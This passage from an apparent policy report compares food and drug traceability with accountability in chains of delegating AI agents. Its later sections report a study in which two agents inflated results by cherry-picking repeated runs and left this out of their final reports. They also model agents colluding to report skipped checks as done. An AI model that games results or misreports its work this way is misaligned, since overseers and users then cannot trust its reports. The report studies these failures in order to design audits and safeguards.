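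The rule was originally due to apply from 20 January 2026. In August 2025 the FDA proposed delaying it by 30 months to give firms more time to coordinate with each other. In November Congress barred the agency from spending that year's funds on enforcement before 20 July 2028, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The FDA estimates that the delay will save firms about $73 million a year, averaged over 20 years, but reduce the rule's benefits by $112 million. Both estimates have wide ranges, so the agency could be wrong about which is larger. Businesses get the savings, while at least part of the loss falls on people who will become ill.

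The drug law also started without a full estimate of its cost to companies. In 2013 the Congressional Budget Office expected one of the bills before Congress to cost the industry at least $6 million a year in licence fees, but did not estimate firms' compliance costs (Gaffney, 2013, *Costs of Proposed Pharmaceutical Track and Trace System Come into Focus*). Wholesalers now pay the largest share of the yearly running costs, about $86,000 each. Manufacturers and repackagers pay about $70,000 each, a pharmacy in a chain $2,000 and any other pharmacy $500.

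By these figures, independent pharmacies pay only 4 percent of the running costs, yet the FDA has given small pharmacies the longest postponement. After the general one-year delay, the agency gave manufacturers until May 2025, wholesalers until August 2025 and larger pharmacies until November 2025. Small pharmacies originally had until November 2026. On 6 August 2026 the FDA extended this to 27 November 2027, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *A Refill on Relief* (2026).

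The exemption applies automatically if the company that owns the pharmacy has 25 or fewer full-time pharmacists and qualified technicians. It also covers suppliers' dealings with these pharmacies, so a wholesaler may lack complete electronic records for part of its sales. The pharmacies must still buy only from authorised firms and refuse packages without the required identifier. The FDA is using the extra time to study whether the pharmacies can afford the necessary software and equipment, which will also test its estimate of $500 a year.

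A pharmacy with good software still needs its suppliers' data. *Pharmaceutical trading partners lagging in exchanging electronic product information* (Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, 2024) cites an undated industry survey in which 75 percent of distributors named "lack of trading partner commitment" as their main obstacle. It also reports that in July 2024, the trade group for pharmacy chains told the FDA that only 25 to 50 percent of manufacturers were sending distributors accurate and complete data.

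The data improved quickly as the deadlines passed. Partnership for DSCSA Governance's *DSCSA Implementation Survey Results* (2025), from an industry body named after the drug law, gives the share of firms that routinely received complete data from at least 80 percent of their suppliers:

| Firms | June 2024 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesalers | 4 percent | 93 percent |
| Pharmacies | 24 percent | 70 percent |

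The samples were small, with 26 wholesalers in the first survey and 16 in the last, and the mix of firms changed each time. Only 15 organisations of all types took part in all four surveys. Their answers also showed steady improvement, but only two of them were pharmacies.

Complete data can still be wrong. Distributors reported a median accuracy of 98.5 percent for data on individual items in June 2025, according to RAPS (2025). In its paperwork statement, the FDA assumes that manufacturers and repackagers label about 4.4 billion packages and cases a year. If the same 1.5 percent error rate applied to all of them, about 66 million would have inaccurate data. Each error can delay a genuine medicine while the buyer and seller resolve it. Four in ten pharmacies in the Partnership for DSCSA Governance's surveys weren't checking the data they received, so they might not notice a clerical error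 or a fake.

### What secrecy costs the investigator

Some firms would lose business if a trace revealed their suppliers. In a chain of seven firms, six pairs trade directly, and adjacent records reveal each pair only to the two firms in it. A history that everyone can read reveals the order of all seven firms, and therefore all 21 possible pairs (7 × 6 ÷ 2). The firms in the other 15 pairs don't yet trade with each other but could start to, cutting out the firms between them.

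A chain of *n* firms has *n* − 1 direct pairs, but an open history reveals all *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Doubling the chain from 7 to 14 firms raises the number of direct pairs from 6 to 13 and the number an open history reveals from 21 to 91. A history that is only passed forward exposes less, because earlier firms don't see later entries.

The US laws mostly protect these relationships by keeping the records with each firm, and the food rule's source references can hide a supplier's name from customers. If someone requests records the FDA has collected, the agency can withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The FDA itself can still obtain the data during an investigation.

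Keeping only adjacent records slows the investigation. Tracing the seven-firm chain from last to first could take six days if each reply takes 24 hours. A government registry would avoid the wait without showing competitors anything new, but the government would see every sale. In an outbreak, the delay can also harm people who eat the food in the meantime.

Secrecy also makes it harder to measure what a recall costs. Private contracts hide most lettuce prices, so Spalding and colleagues had to rely on confidential data from one large processor and assume that its competitors had similar costs.

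### Who wants to be traceable?

A firm that investigators can trace is easier to sue. Pouliot and Sumner (2008), in *Traceability, Liability, and Incentives for Food Safety and Quality*, model a simple chain of farms, marketing firms and consumers, in which either farms or marketers can make the food unsafe. In the model, when an outside change, such as a new law, improves traceability, farms and marketers expect to pay more for the harm they cause, which gives them a reason to supply safer food.

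A simplified example shows how the incentive works. Suppose a farm contaminates some lettuce, causing $1 million of harm. Consumers can identify the marketer 90 percent of the time, and the marketer can then identify the farm half the time. The farm's expected liability is $450,000 (0.9 × 0.5 × $1 million). If better records let the marketer identify the farm 90 percent of the time, its expected liability rises to $810,000.

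But if consumers can identify the marketer only 30 percent of the time, the same improvement raises the farm's expected liability from $150,000 to just $270,000. Pouliot and Sumner likewise find that poor tracing between consumers and marketers weakens farms' incentive to produce safer food. If exempting shops from recording lot codes made tracing from the consumer less reliable, it could therefore affect farms too.

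The incentive depends on the responsible firm paying, and the romaine outbreak shows how contracts can prevent that. The contamination began on a farm, but growers as a group lost very little. Their contracts usually paid a fixed price per planted acre, even if the processor then had the lettuce ploughed under. Processors lost $55.3 million and shops $14.1 million. Some growers without contracts gained at first because safe romaine became scarce and its price rose.

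This is only a partial test of the model, because Spalding and colleagues measured losses from unsold lettuce and changing prices, while Pouliot and Sumner are concerned with liability for unsafe food. The growers' small losses show that finding where a problem began doesn't decide who bears the cost, but they don't show what happened to the farm where investigators found the bacteria.

A firm has a reason to avoid tracing if it increases the firm's expected liability. According to the USDA Economic Research Service, even careful producers may avoid promising safer food because a guarantee could expose them to more liability. Shops have the opposite incentive because without tracing, they find it hard to pass liability back to the supplier at fault, as Bahalou Horeh and Elbakidze note. This may be one reason Walmart kept its own deadline for lot codes after the FDA postponed the federal one.

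Higher prices could repay suppliers for some of the cost. In an experiment that Bahalou Horeh and Elbakidze cite, Chinese consumers were willing to pay 63 cents a pound more for American beef with blockchain tracing than for beef with ordinary digital tracing. But the products were hypothetical, and suppliers would receive the extra money only if shops passed it back along the chain.

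## How do AI agents delegate, and how far does the comparison with recalls hold?

An agent that delegates a task usually sees the request it sent and the result it got back, but not how the other agent did the work or which agents that one delegated to. Visibility is limited in much the same way in food and drug supply chains. But agents can keep records far more easily, they rewrite the task at almost every hop, and withdrawing a faulty agent's permission doesn't undo what it has already done.

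### What passes from A to B to C

Two open protocols cover the connections in the plane ticket example. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an agent to tools, such as a fare database. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, lets one agent ask another to take on a task. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) describes the difference as calling a capability versus asking another agent to do work. The booking agent, B, might accept the assistant's request through A2A and search for fares through MCP.

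*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a developer's guide from the foundation that now hosts both protocols, explains A2A in terms of four objects. An agent card is a file in which B describes its skills, address and how to log in. After reading the card, the assistant, A, sends B a message. B can then open a task, which has a number and a status such as "working", "input required" or "completed". The finished work, here the reservation, is an artifact. A learns nothing about B's tools, memory, model or plan, so companies can cooperate without revealing how their agents work.

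When B hires the payment agent, C, B makes a new request in its own name. Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, point out that an agent in C's position can confirm who is calling, but this alone doesn't show that the traveller authorised the charge.

| | From A to B | From B to C |
|---|---|---|
| Task text | "Book a flight to Lisbon under 300 euros" | "Charge 240 euros to this card" |
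| Credential | Proof that A is calling | Proof that B is calling, or a credential B got from A |
| What comes back | A reservation and a status | A receipt and a status |
| What the delegator doesn't see | B's searches, the fares it rejected, and C | C's checks, and anyone C hired |

The task text is often a summary. *Empirical Comparison of Agent Communication Protocols for Task Orchestration* (2026) reports tests in which specialist agents working through A2A each handled about 2,263 tokens, or pieces of words, on complex queries, while a single agent using MCP handled 34,959. Much of the difference comes from dividing the work, since a payment agent doesn't need a list of fares. But an agent that receives only a small part of the conversation is less likely to notice that the word "refundable" is missing.

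Credentials don't pass along a chain easily. OAuth, the standard behind the "Allow" buttons that give an app limited access to an account, works well for one hop but not for several, according to *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026). An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes two common outcomes. Either B passes on the credential it received, which gives C more access than it needs, or C has no credential from the traveller and nobody can track whose permission it used. The article's author is developing a protocol to solve this problem, so has an interest in drawing attention to it.

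Developers can choose to reveal more. A2A doesn't define how to send an agent's tool calls or reasoning, according to documentation from tRPC Group, which makes software for building agents. The group added its own method because some users wanted this information for debugging and audits. *A2A Extensions* (Stephens, Bu and colleagues, 2025) describes an optional Google extension that would let B send back a log of its steps with the traveller's ticket, including C's log if C also supports the extension.

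In *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, Kang and Diponegoro (2026) found that neither A2A nor MCP defines a log that would reveal tampering, so using A2A doesn't guarantee that even adjacent hops can be traced reliably. Each agent deals directly with its neighbours, but whether it keeps a usable record depends on the company that built it.

### One company or several

If one company runs A, B and C, it can give the traveller's request a number and have all three agents write to the same log. It can also read every instruction and compare each agent's input with its output. Keeping a full-chain record then mostly takes good engineering.

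Companies don't always do this. In one of O'Reilly's examples, a finance assistant with access to customer transactions has a second agent summarise them. The second agent can then work with customer records although nobody decided to give it access. If several agents share an account, nobody can tell from the log which of them acted. This weakness may be common, since Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which 45.6 percent of organisations ran agents on shared keys.

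When A, B and C belong to different companies, each company has its own log. To join the logs, the companies need a common task number, compatible formats and a reason to answer each other's questions. An agent may also delegate to one it has never worked with. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish this from delegating to a sub-agent whose abilities are fully known, or to an outside agent that has earned trust. The three options differ in cost and in how confident the delegator can be.

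In a 2023 paper on algorithmic supply chains, Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh used the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what an actor can see along its supply chain. *Position is Power* (2025) applies the idea to system prompts, the standing instructions that companies give to AI models. Several companies in a chain may each add instructions that change the model's behaviour, but each can see only its own.

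The traveller can see no further than A, and A can see no further than B. Adjacent-hop tracing keeps these limits and relies on each hop being visible to the two parties on either side of it. A full-chain record lets at least one party see the whole path.

### 310 cards on 36 million domains

Cross-company delegation through public A2A agents still appears to be rare. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) checked 36.1 million internet domains for agent cards and found 310 valid ones, about one per 116,000 domains. Ghumare reports that more than 150 organisations support A2A, but that figure doesn't show how often their agents delegate to each other.

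The search could not find agents on private networks or those that companies connect by direct arrangement. It also counted cards rather than tasks, and one popular agent might take part in thousands of chains a day.

A survey of developers also suggests that few agents worked mainly for other software in 2025. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) asked who used agents that were in service or in pilot projects. Of the 67 agents with answers, only 8 percent, or about five, mainly served other software, some of which may have belonged to the same company. Moreover, 68 percent of the agents took no more than ten steps before a person intervened, which leaves little room for long unattended chains.

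The survey covered whom the agents served but not whom they delegated to, so an assistant that works for a person could still delegate to another company. The answers also predate A2A's first stable version, which came out in March 2026.

Connections to tools are much more common. In *How are AI agents used?*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Stein (2026) counted 177,436 public MCP tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. A tool can belong to another company, such as a bank, so using one can also be a cross-company hop. But many are programs that people download and run themselves, and the study doesn't show how many calls cross between companies.

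Better figures would require companies to disclose more. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for public information on 30 leading agents and found that information about how the agents interact with other systems was among the most incomplete. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes the evidence about dependencies between organisations as underdeveloped.

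### Secrets and shared blame

Chains of agents resemble food supply chains most closely in their business relationships. If A's owner learned that C handles B's payments, it could hire C directly and cut B out, just as a shop could bypass its distributor. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that knowledge of risks tends to stay with individual firms in an AI supply chain, most likely because of commercial confidentiality. This favours the designs in which each firm keeps its own records, which are assembled on request for investigations.

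Blame can also be hard to assign. According to the same paper, a risk may come from the way several firms' technologies interact rather than from any one firm's decision. Suppose A's owner assumes that booking agents choose refundable fares by default, while B's owner assumes that customers will ask for one. Each can blame the other for the traveller's useless ticket. Both firms should have a copy of A's request, so adjacent records would show what A asked for, but not which firm should have checked that the fare was refundable.

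### Cheap records of rewritten tasks

Food firms have to scan cases and copy lot codes from paper, whereas agents' messages are already digital. Donno and colleagues simulated an insurance claim with four parties and added signed evidence of identity and permission to each request. Processing a request took a median of 5.11 milliseconds, and the message grew from 513 to 3,870 bytes. At that size, a million requests would fill less than four gigabytes. The test ran on one computer and left out network delays and permanent storage, so a real system would have more overhead, but probably still far less than scanning boxes.

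Low recording costs weaken the case for leaving hops unrecorded, as the EU medicines system often does, but they don't determine who should hold the records. Passing the history along the chain would give every later agent a copy of the traveller's details, and cheap storage doesn't reduce the harm from a leak.

In food recalls, a lot code saves investigators time because they can skip the firms that leave the product unchanged. Agents seldom pass a message on unchanged. In the plane ticket example, both A and B rewrite the task. If each rewrite needed a new code, as each transformation of food does, the code would point back only one hop and save investigators no time.

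Agents could keep one task number throughout the chain, even when they rewrite the text. That would help investigators find the right records, but they would still need each agent's input and output to discover where "refundable" disappeared. Frequent rewriting is therefore a reason to send the history along with the task, or at least the traveller's original words. If B had those words, it could notice the missing condition before it booked the flight, whereas assembling the history on request would reveal the mistake only afterwards.

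### Branches, copies and strangers

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that delegation can branch and merge. If one agent hires three others, each of those hires three more, and each of the nine does the same, the task involves 39 hops (3 + 9 + 27).

Suppose an investigator starts with A and asks all the agents at each level at once. If every reply takes 24 hours, the time US food firms are allowed, finding all 39 hops takes three days, although the agents may have finished the task in under a minute. Agents' owners could automate their replies, but some of the agents may no longer be running by then, so the owners need to record each hop as it happens.

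A travelling history that only moves forward works poorly here. Each of the 27 agents at the ends of the branches would have a history of just three hops, and somebody would have to collect all 27 to see the whole task. A central registry suits branching better, and so does a history that returns to A with the results, as in Google's optional extension.

Food and drug firms also tend to trade repeatedly with the same partners, and knowing those partners can speed up a trace, as it did for one restaurant chain in the 2012 pilots. But an agent may choose a partner by reading that partner's card and never deal with it again, so nobody will remember the connection if the record is missing.

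Copying is another problem for the comparison with recalls. Otsuka and colleagues explain that the same agent can run as thousands of simultaneous copies, and that agents can share credentials. Fake Ozempic pens were detected because every box had the same serial number, but it may be normal for the same agent identity to appear in many places.

Useful records would therefore need to identify both the agent's version, which corresponds to a lot, and the individual running copy, which corresponds to a package. A faulty version could affect many chains, since Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of 30 leading agents depended on the GPT, Claude and Gemini families of models. Officials would need a registry of who runs a faulty version to warn everyone who uses it, rather than a record of every hop. A stolen credential is harder to trace, because investigators need to know which copy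 used it at each hop. A central registry could compare those uses as they happen, much as Turkey's database compares reports of drug sales.

### When a recall comes too late

Some harm is permanent in both kinds of chain. Nobody can recall lettuce that a customer has eaten. But food often spends days in lorries and on shelves, which leaves time for a recall, whereas an agent can send money or delete a database within seconds of receiving the instruction.

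Stein estimates, mainly from download figures, that tools for changing things, rather than reading or analysing them, grew from 27 to 65 percent of agents' tool use over 16 months. Most of these tools are for medium-stakes work such as editing files, but some can make irreversible cryptocurrency transfers. Tomašev and colleagues argue that irreversible tasks need stricter controls than reversible ones such as drafting an email.

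This favours a check before the action, like the scan a European pharmacist does before handing over a box. C could ask a service acting for the traveller whether the charge matches the original request. The check would supplement the records.

The closest equivalent of a recall is revocation, which withdraws an agent's permission to act and any permissions it has passed on. Revocation can work better than a recall in one respect. Shop staff had to take ByHeart's formula off the shelves by hand, and some never did. If C has to confirm its permission before every charge, one database change can stop all copies of C at once, just as deactivating a box's number in the EU system warns any pharmacist who scans the box.

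But revocation can miss an agent that uses a borrowed credential or doesn't recheck its permission. It can also interrupt work that is going well, whereas taking lettuce off a shelf rarely interrupts a customer's purchase. If someone revokes B's permission after it has reserved a seat but before it has paid, the traveller may lose the flight.

People also learn from a public recall that they may already have the faulty product. Revoking B's permission would prevent further bad bookings, but travellers who already hold the wrong kind of ticket wouldn't find out from it. Under adjacent-hop tracing, B's records would list only the assistants that hired it, and each assistant's owner would have to find the affected customers.

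## Can each agent be made to answer for the next one?

A contract can make each agent's owner answer for the agents it hires, but only if the owner can pay for their mistakes and somebody can inspect the work itself. Signed reports are not enough, because an agent can save money by skipping a check and reporting it as done. In a recent test, agents also left the most important facts out of reports on their own work.

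### B signs for C

Tomašev and colleagues propose a form of adjacent-hop accountability in which each agent supervises only the agents it hires. In the plane ticket example, the booking agent, B, monitors the payment agent, C. B then writes a short report on C's performance, signs it cryptographically and sends it to the assistant, A, with its own progress update. Their sample report lists C's sub-task as completed, with a quality score of 0.87 and the computing time used. Such a report is an attestation, a signed statement by one party about what it or the party below it did.

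When B delivers the reservation, A checks B's own work and whether B properly verified C's work. For the second check, A examines a signed statement from C that B passes on. If C had hired a fourth agent, C would have collected a signed statement from that agent, and B would pass both statements to A.

A doesn't monitor C directly, partly because it has no contract with C and so no right to demand anything from it. B may also want to hide its supplier from its customer. The agents may use different monitoring methods, or have agreed to different amounts of monitoring because some have better reputations than others. The arrangement also keeps each agent's job manageable, since the first agent in the 39-hop task from the last section would deal with three agents rather than 39.

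In this proposal, handing over C's signed statement conflicts with keeping B's supplier secret, because A can see who signed it. C could sign under a pseudonym, but then someone A trusts would have to confirm that the pseudonym belongs to a separate company. Otherwise B could write C's statement itself.

The proposal from Tomašev and colleagues combines the two approaches. Each agent would judge only its neighbour's work, but an unalterable record would show who delegated what to whom along the whole chain.

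### Who pays the traveller

Liability in this design follows the contracts, so each agent's owner is liable to its own customer even when a subcontractor made the mistake. Suppose C charges the traveller's card 240 euros twice. The traveller claims the extra 240 euros from A's owner, who claims it from B's owner, who claims it from C's.

This is convenient for the traveller, who doesn't need to know that B or C exists. But the company that caused the loss ends up paying for it only if every contract in between allows that. If B's terms limit its liability to its fee of 5 euros, A's owner has to pay the other 235. If B's owner has gone out of business, A's owner may bear the whole loss, unless a statute gives it a claim against C.

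In a long chain, the user can't reasonably audit a distant agent, and Tomašev and colleagues worry that nobody will end up accountable. They suggest "liability firebreaks", points in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down, which in effect insures the user, or stop and ask the human principal for fresh authority. Before hiring C, B would either accept liability for whatever C does or ask the traveller to approve the handover.

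If B accepts liability, the traveller only has to claim against B's owner, however many other agents B uses. Someone still has to find out which agent failed, at least so that it isn't hired again.

Asking the traveller takes time, and the fare may sell out while they are asleep. Asking may also achieve little. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests start approving them without much thought, and that a chain may include a person mainly to absorb the blame. A traveller who approves a payment agent they have never heard of takes on risk without gaining real control. These requests therefore make most sense when the stakes are high or the agent can't undo the action.

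### When a middle party costs nothing

Economists have studied a similar arrangement among firms. In *Hierarchical Decentralization of Incentive Contracts*, Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein (1995) ask when a buyer loses nothing by dealing with one supplier and letting that supplier hire another.

In the paper's model, two suppliers contribute to a joint product. Each knows its own costs, which the buyer doesn't know. The buyer could contract with both suppliers directly or use a middle party. Because communication is free, contracting directly is never worse, so the question is whether using a middle party is worse.

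*Decentralization, Hierarchies, and Incentives*, a survey by Mookherjee (2006), describes two problems that can arise when a buyer lets its first supplier handle the subcontracting. The supplier may keep too much of the work because it profits more from its own production. It can also add a markup, because it knows what the subcontractor charges and the buyer doesn't.

Suppose B can either charge cards itself or give the job to C. If B does it, A pays 12 cents per charge and B makes a profit of 3 cents. If C does it, A pays only 9 cents but B makes only 1 cent. A would prefer B to use C, but B keeps the work. A can change this by paying B a bonus of 2.5 cents for every charge C handles. A then pays 11.5 cents and B makes 3.5, so both are better off. But to pay the right bonus, A has to know how many charges C handled.

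Using a middle party costs the buyer nothing if three conditions hold:

1. The buyer can observe how much the first supplier produces itself, or what it pays the subcontractor.
2. The buyer and the first supplier agree their contract before the first supplier communicates or makes a deal with the subcontractor.
3. The first supplier is indifferent to risk and can bear any loss.

The second and third conditions let the buyer recover the first supplier's expected extra profit in advance, for example by paying a lower fixed fee. A supplier that already knew the subcontractor's price could refuse the contract whenever the fee was too low, and a supplier with no money could not risk a loss. Mookherjee reports that under the same conditions, a chain with more layers also costs the buyer nothing extra, if its structure matches the way the work divides.

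These conditions are also generally necessary. The main exception is that the buyer doesn't need to observe the split if neither supplier can do any of the other's work. That would be the case if B had no means of charging cards.

For agents, the first condition means that A has to see slightly past B. A needs a quantity or a price, but not C's name, so B could keep its supplier secret. The A2A protocol doesn't reveal either figure by default. The second condition may often fail, because B could have a standing agreement with C long before A contacts it. The third depends on how much money B's owner has.

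Delegation can also be better than direct control. Mookherjee explains that if suppliers can't tell the buyer everything they know, the first supplier can make better production decisions using its own detailed information. In a common type of model, this advantage outweighs the loss of control as long as the same three conditions hold. B may similarly know things about payment agents that it can't fit into a message to A.

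However, the 1995 model is about hidden costs and leaves out careless work and skipped checks. It can show that A doesn't overpay for using B, but not that B's report on C is true.

### When B and C keep quiet together

The bonus in the card example gives B and C a reason to cheat. B could charge a card itself, report that C did it and share the 2.5 cents with C. Mookherjee points out this weakness in the 1995 solution, which assumes that the suppliers don't collude.

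Jean Tirole's 1986 paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* models collusion. An employer hires a supervisor to watch a worker. The worker knows how easy the job is, and the supervisor sometimes obtains proof of it, which the supervisor can hide but can't forge. If the job is easy, the worker doesn't want the employer to find out and may pay the supervisor to stay silent.

The employer can prevent this by making an honest report worth at least as much to the supervisor as the worker would pay for silence. This makes supervision more expensive, so the employer may rely on it less. Suppose C saves 20 cents on each charge by skipping a fraud check. C could offer B almost all of that to report that the check took place, so A would have to make an honest report worth about 20 cents per charge to B.

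Tirole assumes that the supervisor and the worker will keep their secret bargain, even though they could hardly ask a court to enforce it. This may be too pessimistic for agents that deal with each other only once. He also assumes that the supervisor can hide evidence but not invent it. That is too optimistic for attestations, because B can make up a quality score, much as the wholesaler Safe Chain Solutions sold HIV medicine with false histories. C's signature prevents B from forging C's statement only if C is not part of the scheme. If one company owns both agents, they can collude without a bribe.

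Later models lead to different conclusions about whether an employer should put the supervisor in charge when collusion is possible. Mookherjee describes one in which delegating to the supervisor is as good as keeping control, and another in which it is generally worse. The models differ mainly in what the supervisor knows about the worker's costs. Economic theory therefore doesn't settle whether A should leave C to B, but it suggests that A should not treat B's report and C's statement as independent evidence.

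### The price of a skipped check

A can't watch B check every charge, but it can audit some of them at random. Let *c* be the amount B saves by skipping a check, *a* the share of charges that A audits, and *F* the penalty if A catches B. If an audit always reveals a skipped check, B expects to lose *aF* by skipping one, so the penalty deters B only if *aF* is greater than *c*.

Suppose a check costs B 5 cents and A audits one charge in 100. The penalty then has to be more than 5 euros. If A audits only one in 1,000, it has to be more than 50 euros.

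If C pays B to stay silent, the penalty must also outweigh the bribe. A bribe of up to 20 cents raises B's gain to as much as 25 cents per charge, so at the original audit rate the penalty has to rise from 5 to 25 euros.

The calculation also depends on what the auditor can see. If A only rereads B's signed reports, a report of a check that B skipped looks the same as an honest one. A then has no chance of catching B, and no penalty is large enough to deter B. The audit has to examine what C did.

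Even then, a skipped check may leave no trace if C did the job correctly. Suppose the auditor can catch B only when C made a mistake, which happens in 2 percent of charges. B's expected loss falls to 2 percent of *aF*, so the penalty has to exceed 250 euros rather than 5. A could lower this minimum by requiring B to keep evidence of each check, such as the data it compared and the result, so that an auditor can detect a missing check even when the charge was correct.

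A has no right to inspect C's output when contracts bind only adjacent agents. B would have to include that right in its contract with C, and C would have to do the same with any agent it hires. An independent auditor could use the right without telling A who C is. The auditor, not B, should choose which charges to inspect, and should do so after C has finished, so that C can't take extra care with those.

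Some facts are available without B's help. The traveller's card statement shows how much C charged, and the airline can confirm whether the ticket is refundable.

### What gets lost in a handover

Even honest agents can pass on bad information if the content changes from one agent to the next. How much it changes seems to depend on whether the agents copy or rework it.

*Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) tested how well models copy messages along a chain. Each message contained 12 invented facts, such as names, quantities and deadlines, and passed through six hops. At each hop, a model saw only the previous message and had to pass on everything in it. A strong model preserved at least 97 percent of the facts in all five message formats, while a small model with 1.5 billion parameters preserved between 61 and 82 percent, depending on the format.

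The strong model preserved all the facts when it was simply told to include every fact and copy names and numbers exactly. Also asking it to analyse the message at each hop made little difference.

Using the small model, Zeng also replaced a name with a wrong one after the third hop. The wrong name was still there after the sixth hop in 83 to 100 percent of the chains, again depending on the format. Nothing else in the message revealed the right name, so later agents could not correct it.

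Adjacent checks can also miss such an error. If A left "refundable" out of its request, B checks C's work only against B's own instruction, and A may check B's work only against that incomplete request.

Agents that rework the content may lose much more. Zeng cites an experiment by Ao and colleagues in which accuracy fell from 90.7 to 22.5 percent over five stages of delegation. Zeng suggests that accuracy drops this sharply when agents rework the content or when the model is weak.

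Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested how well 19 models rework documents from 52 professional fields. They gave each model pairs of opposite instructions, such as splitting an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merging them back into one. A model that made no mistakes would end up with the original document.

After ten such pairs, or 20 edits, three of the leading models of the time (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4) had lost or corrupted an average of 25 percent of the content, or about 1.4 percent per edit. Laban and colleagues found that the damage came from occasional serious errors rather than gradual loss, so B could spot-check several good results from C and still miss a bad one. The exception was Python code, which 17 of the 19 models kept almost intact.

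The same model made every edit in this experiment's series, each in a new session, so the experiment doesn't directly measure handovers between companies. More capable models have come out since. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the group's standard for an employee. This suggests somebody should still check the newest models' work, but it doesn't show how much they lose in a handover.

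Doubts can also disappear as information passes between agents. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) passed information between AI models 100 times, and claims that began as tentative ended up sounding certain. When the last model rewrote the result for a human reader, it recovered almost none of what had been lost. Similarly, *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (2025) tested a system that interviews one person and answers another's questions, and found that it presented stated facts, inferences and uncertain claims with equal confidence.

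A needs to know from B's attestation how sure B is. If an airline's agent tells B that a fare is probably refundable, B may tell A only that it is refundable. A single quality score, such as 0.87, doesn't show whether B checked the job thoroughly or the job merely looked fine.

### Reports that leave out the important part

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes what two AI agents reported after failing at a difficult task. Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of computing time each to invent a better way to train a model. Epoch AI then compared their results with a recent method by human researchers that neither agent had seen. After adjusting for slower training, Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement. Fable achieved none.

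Both agents made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and picking the best. Some runs score higher by chance, so this makes even a useless method look like an improvement. The agents' working records show that both understood this, and Fable described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable's final report mentioned its repeats only in passing and for some of the results, and Sol's report didn't mention its own.

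Both reports also described the new methods in detail but barely acknowledged the existing work behind them. Owen and Bye conclude that the reports weren't directly untrue but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already existed, or both.

A cryptographic signature would have made no difference, because a misleading report can have a valid signature. The signature would prove which agent wrote the report and that nobody had altered it since, which would be useful in a dispute. The reviewers found the problem because they could read the agents' working records. In the chain that Tomašev and colleagues propose, B might have C's records, but A would normally receive only B's summary and C's signed statement.

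This was one task with two agents, and they were reporting on their own work rather than a subcontractor's. B might be stricter with C than with itself, especially if it has to pay for C's mistakes. But B gets paid when A accepts the result, so it also has a reason to make C's work look good.

Owen and Bye couldn't tell whether the agents were cheating deliberately, confused or inconsistent. Penalties may work in any of these cases, but only through the agent's owner. A fine gives the owner a reason to fix or replace a model that misreports, even if the fine doesn't directly affect the model's behavior.

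Gaps in honest reporting also add up along a chain, as gaps in food records do. Suppose C hires a fourth agent, D, whose mistakes only C can see. If C, B and A each pass on bad news nine times out of ten, the traveller learns of about 73 percent of D's mistakes.

### Certificates, bonds and insurance

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party certify B's monitoring, to help A trust B's checks. But a certificate shows only that B had a good procedure when inspected, and B can skip that procedure on any later job. Tomašev and colleagues expect competition on price and speed to encourage skipping checks, and want rules that make some checks compulsory, for example in financial transactions.

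Special hardware could let A confirm that B is still running the certified checking program. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) explains that some processors can prove to an outsider which program they are running, a technique called remote attestation. This would make it harder for B to skip checks secretly, but the certified program could still misjudge C's work, particularly if it relies on a language model. The paper also lists combining such proofs across a chain of several agents as an unsolved problem.

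A bond ensures that some money is available for a penalty. Under the proposal, B deposits money before it starts. A then has a fixed period to dispute the result, and has to deposit a matching amount to do so. If software can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who gets the money. If A doesn't object in time, B gets its deposit back.

Some mistakes take longer to appear. The traveller may not discover that the ticket isn't refundable until they try to cancel it weeks later. By then B may have its deposit back, and the only sanction left in the proposal is a lower reputation score, which matters little to an owner who can start again with a new agent under another name.

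A longer dispute period would catch more mistakes but tie up more money. If B handles 10,000 bookings a day and deposits 100 euros for each, a one-day period ties up 1 million euros and a 30-day period ties up 30 million. Smaller deposits require more audits. In the example where A could catch B only when C made a mistake, auditing one charge in 100 deterred B only if the penalty was more than 250 euros. If B can lose only its 100-euro deposit, A has to audit more than one charge in 40.

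An insurer can pay the traveller when B can't, and Tomašev and colleagues want insurers to cover harm that the other safeguards fail to prevent. But once B is insured, it has less to lose by skipping a check. The insurer can counter this by charging careless agents more, but to identify them it needs the same access to C's work as an auditor. It also has to prepare for many claims at once, because most leading agents depend on the same few families of models, and one faulty update could affect thousands of bookings.

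All these remedies depend on how much B's owner can afford. Mookherjee notes that the theory of costless delegation best fits large, wealthy contractors. An agent's owner may be a start-up with little money, and large compulsory deposits could keep such firms out of the market. They could still work behind a bigger company that accepts liability for them, which would make that company the natural place for a firebreak.

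Most established travel companies could refund a 240-euro ticket. But if B were trading $50,000 at a time, like Alice's agent in the first section, one mistake could cost more than a small owner has. Whoever hired B would then have to cover the rest, so they would have good reason to ask about C before the work began.

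## How would a record of every hop work for AI agents?

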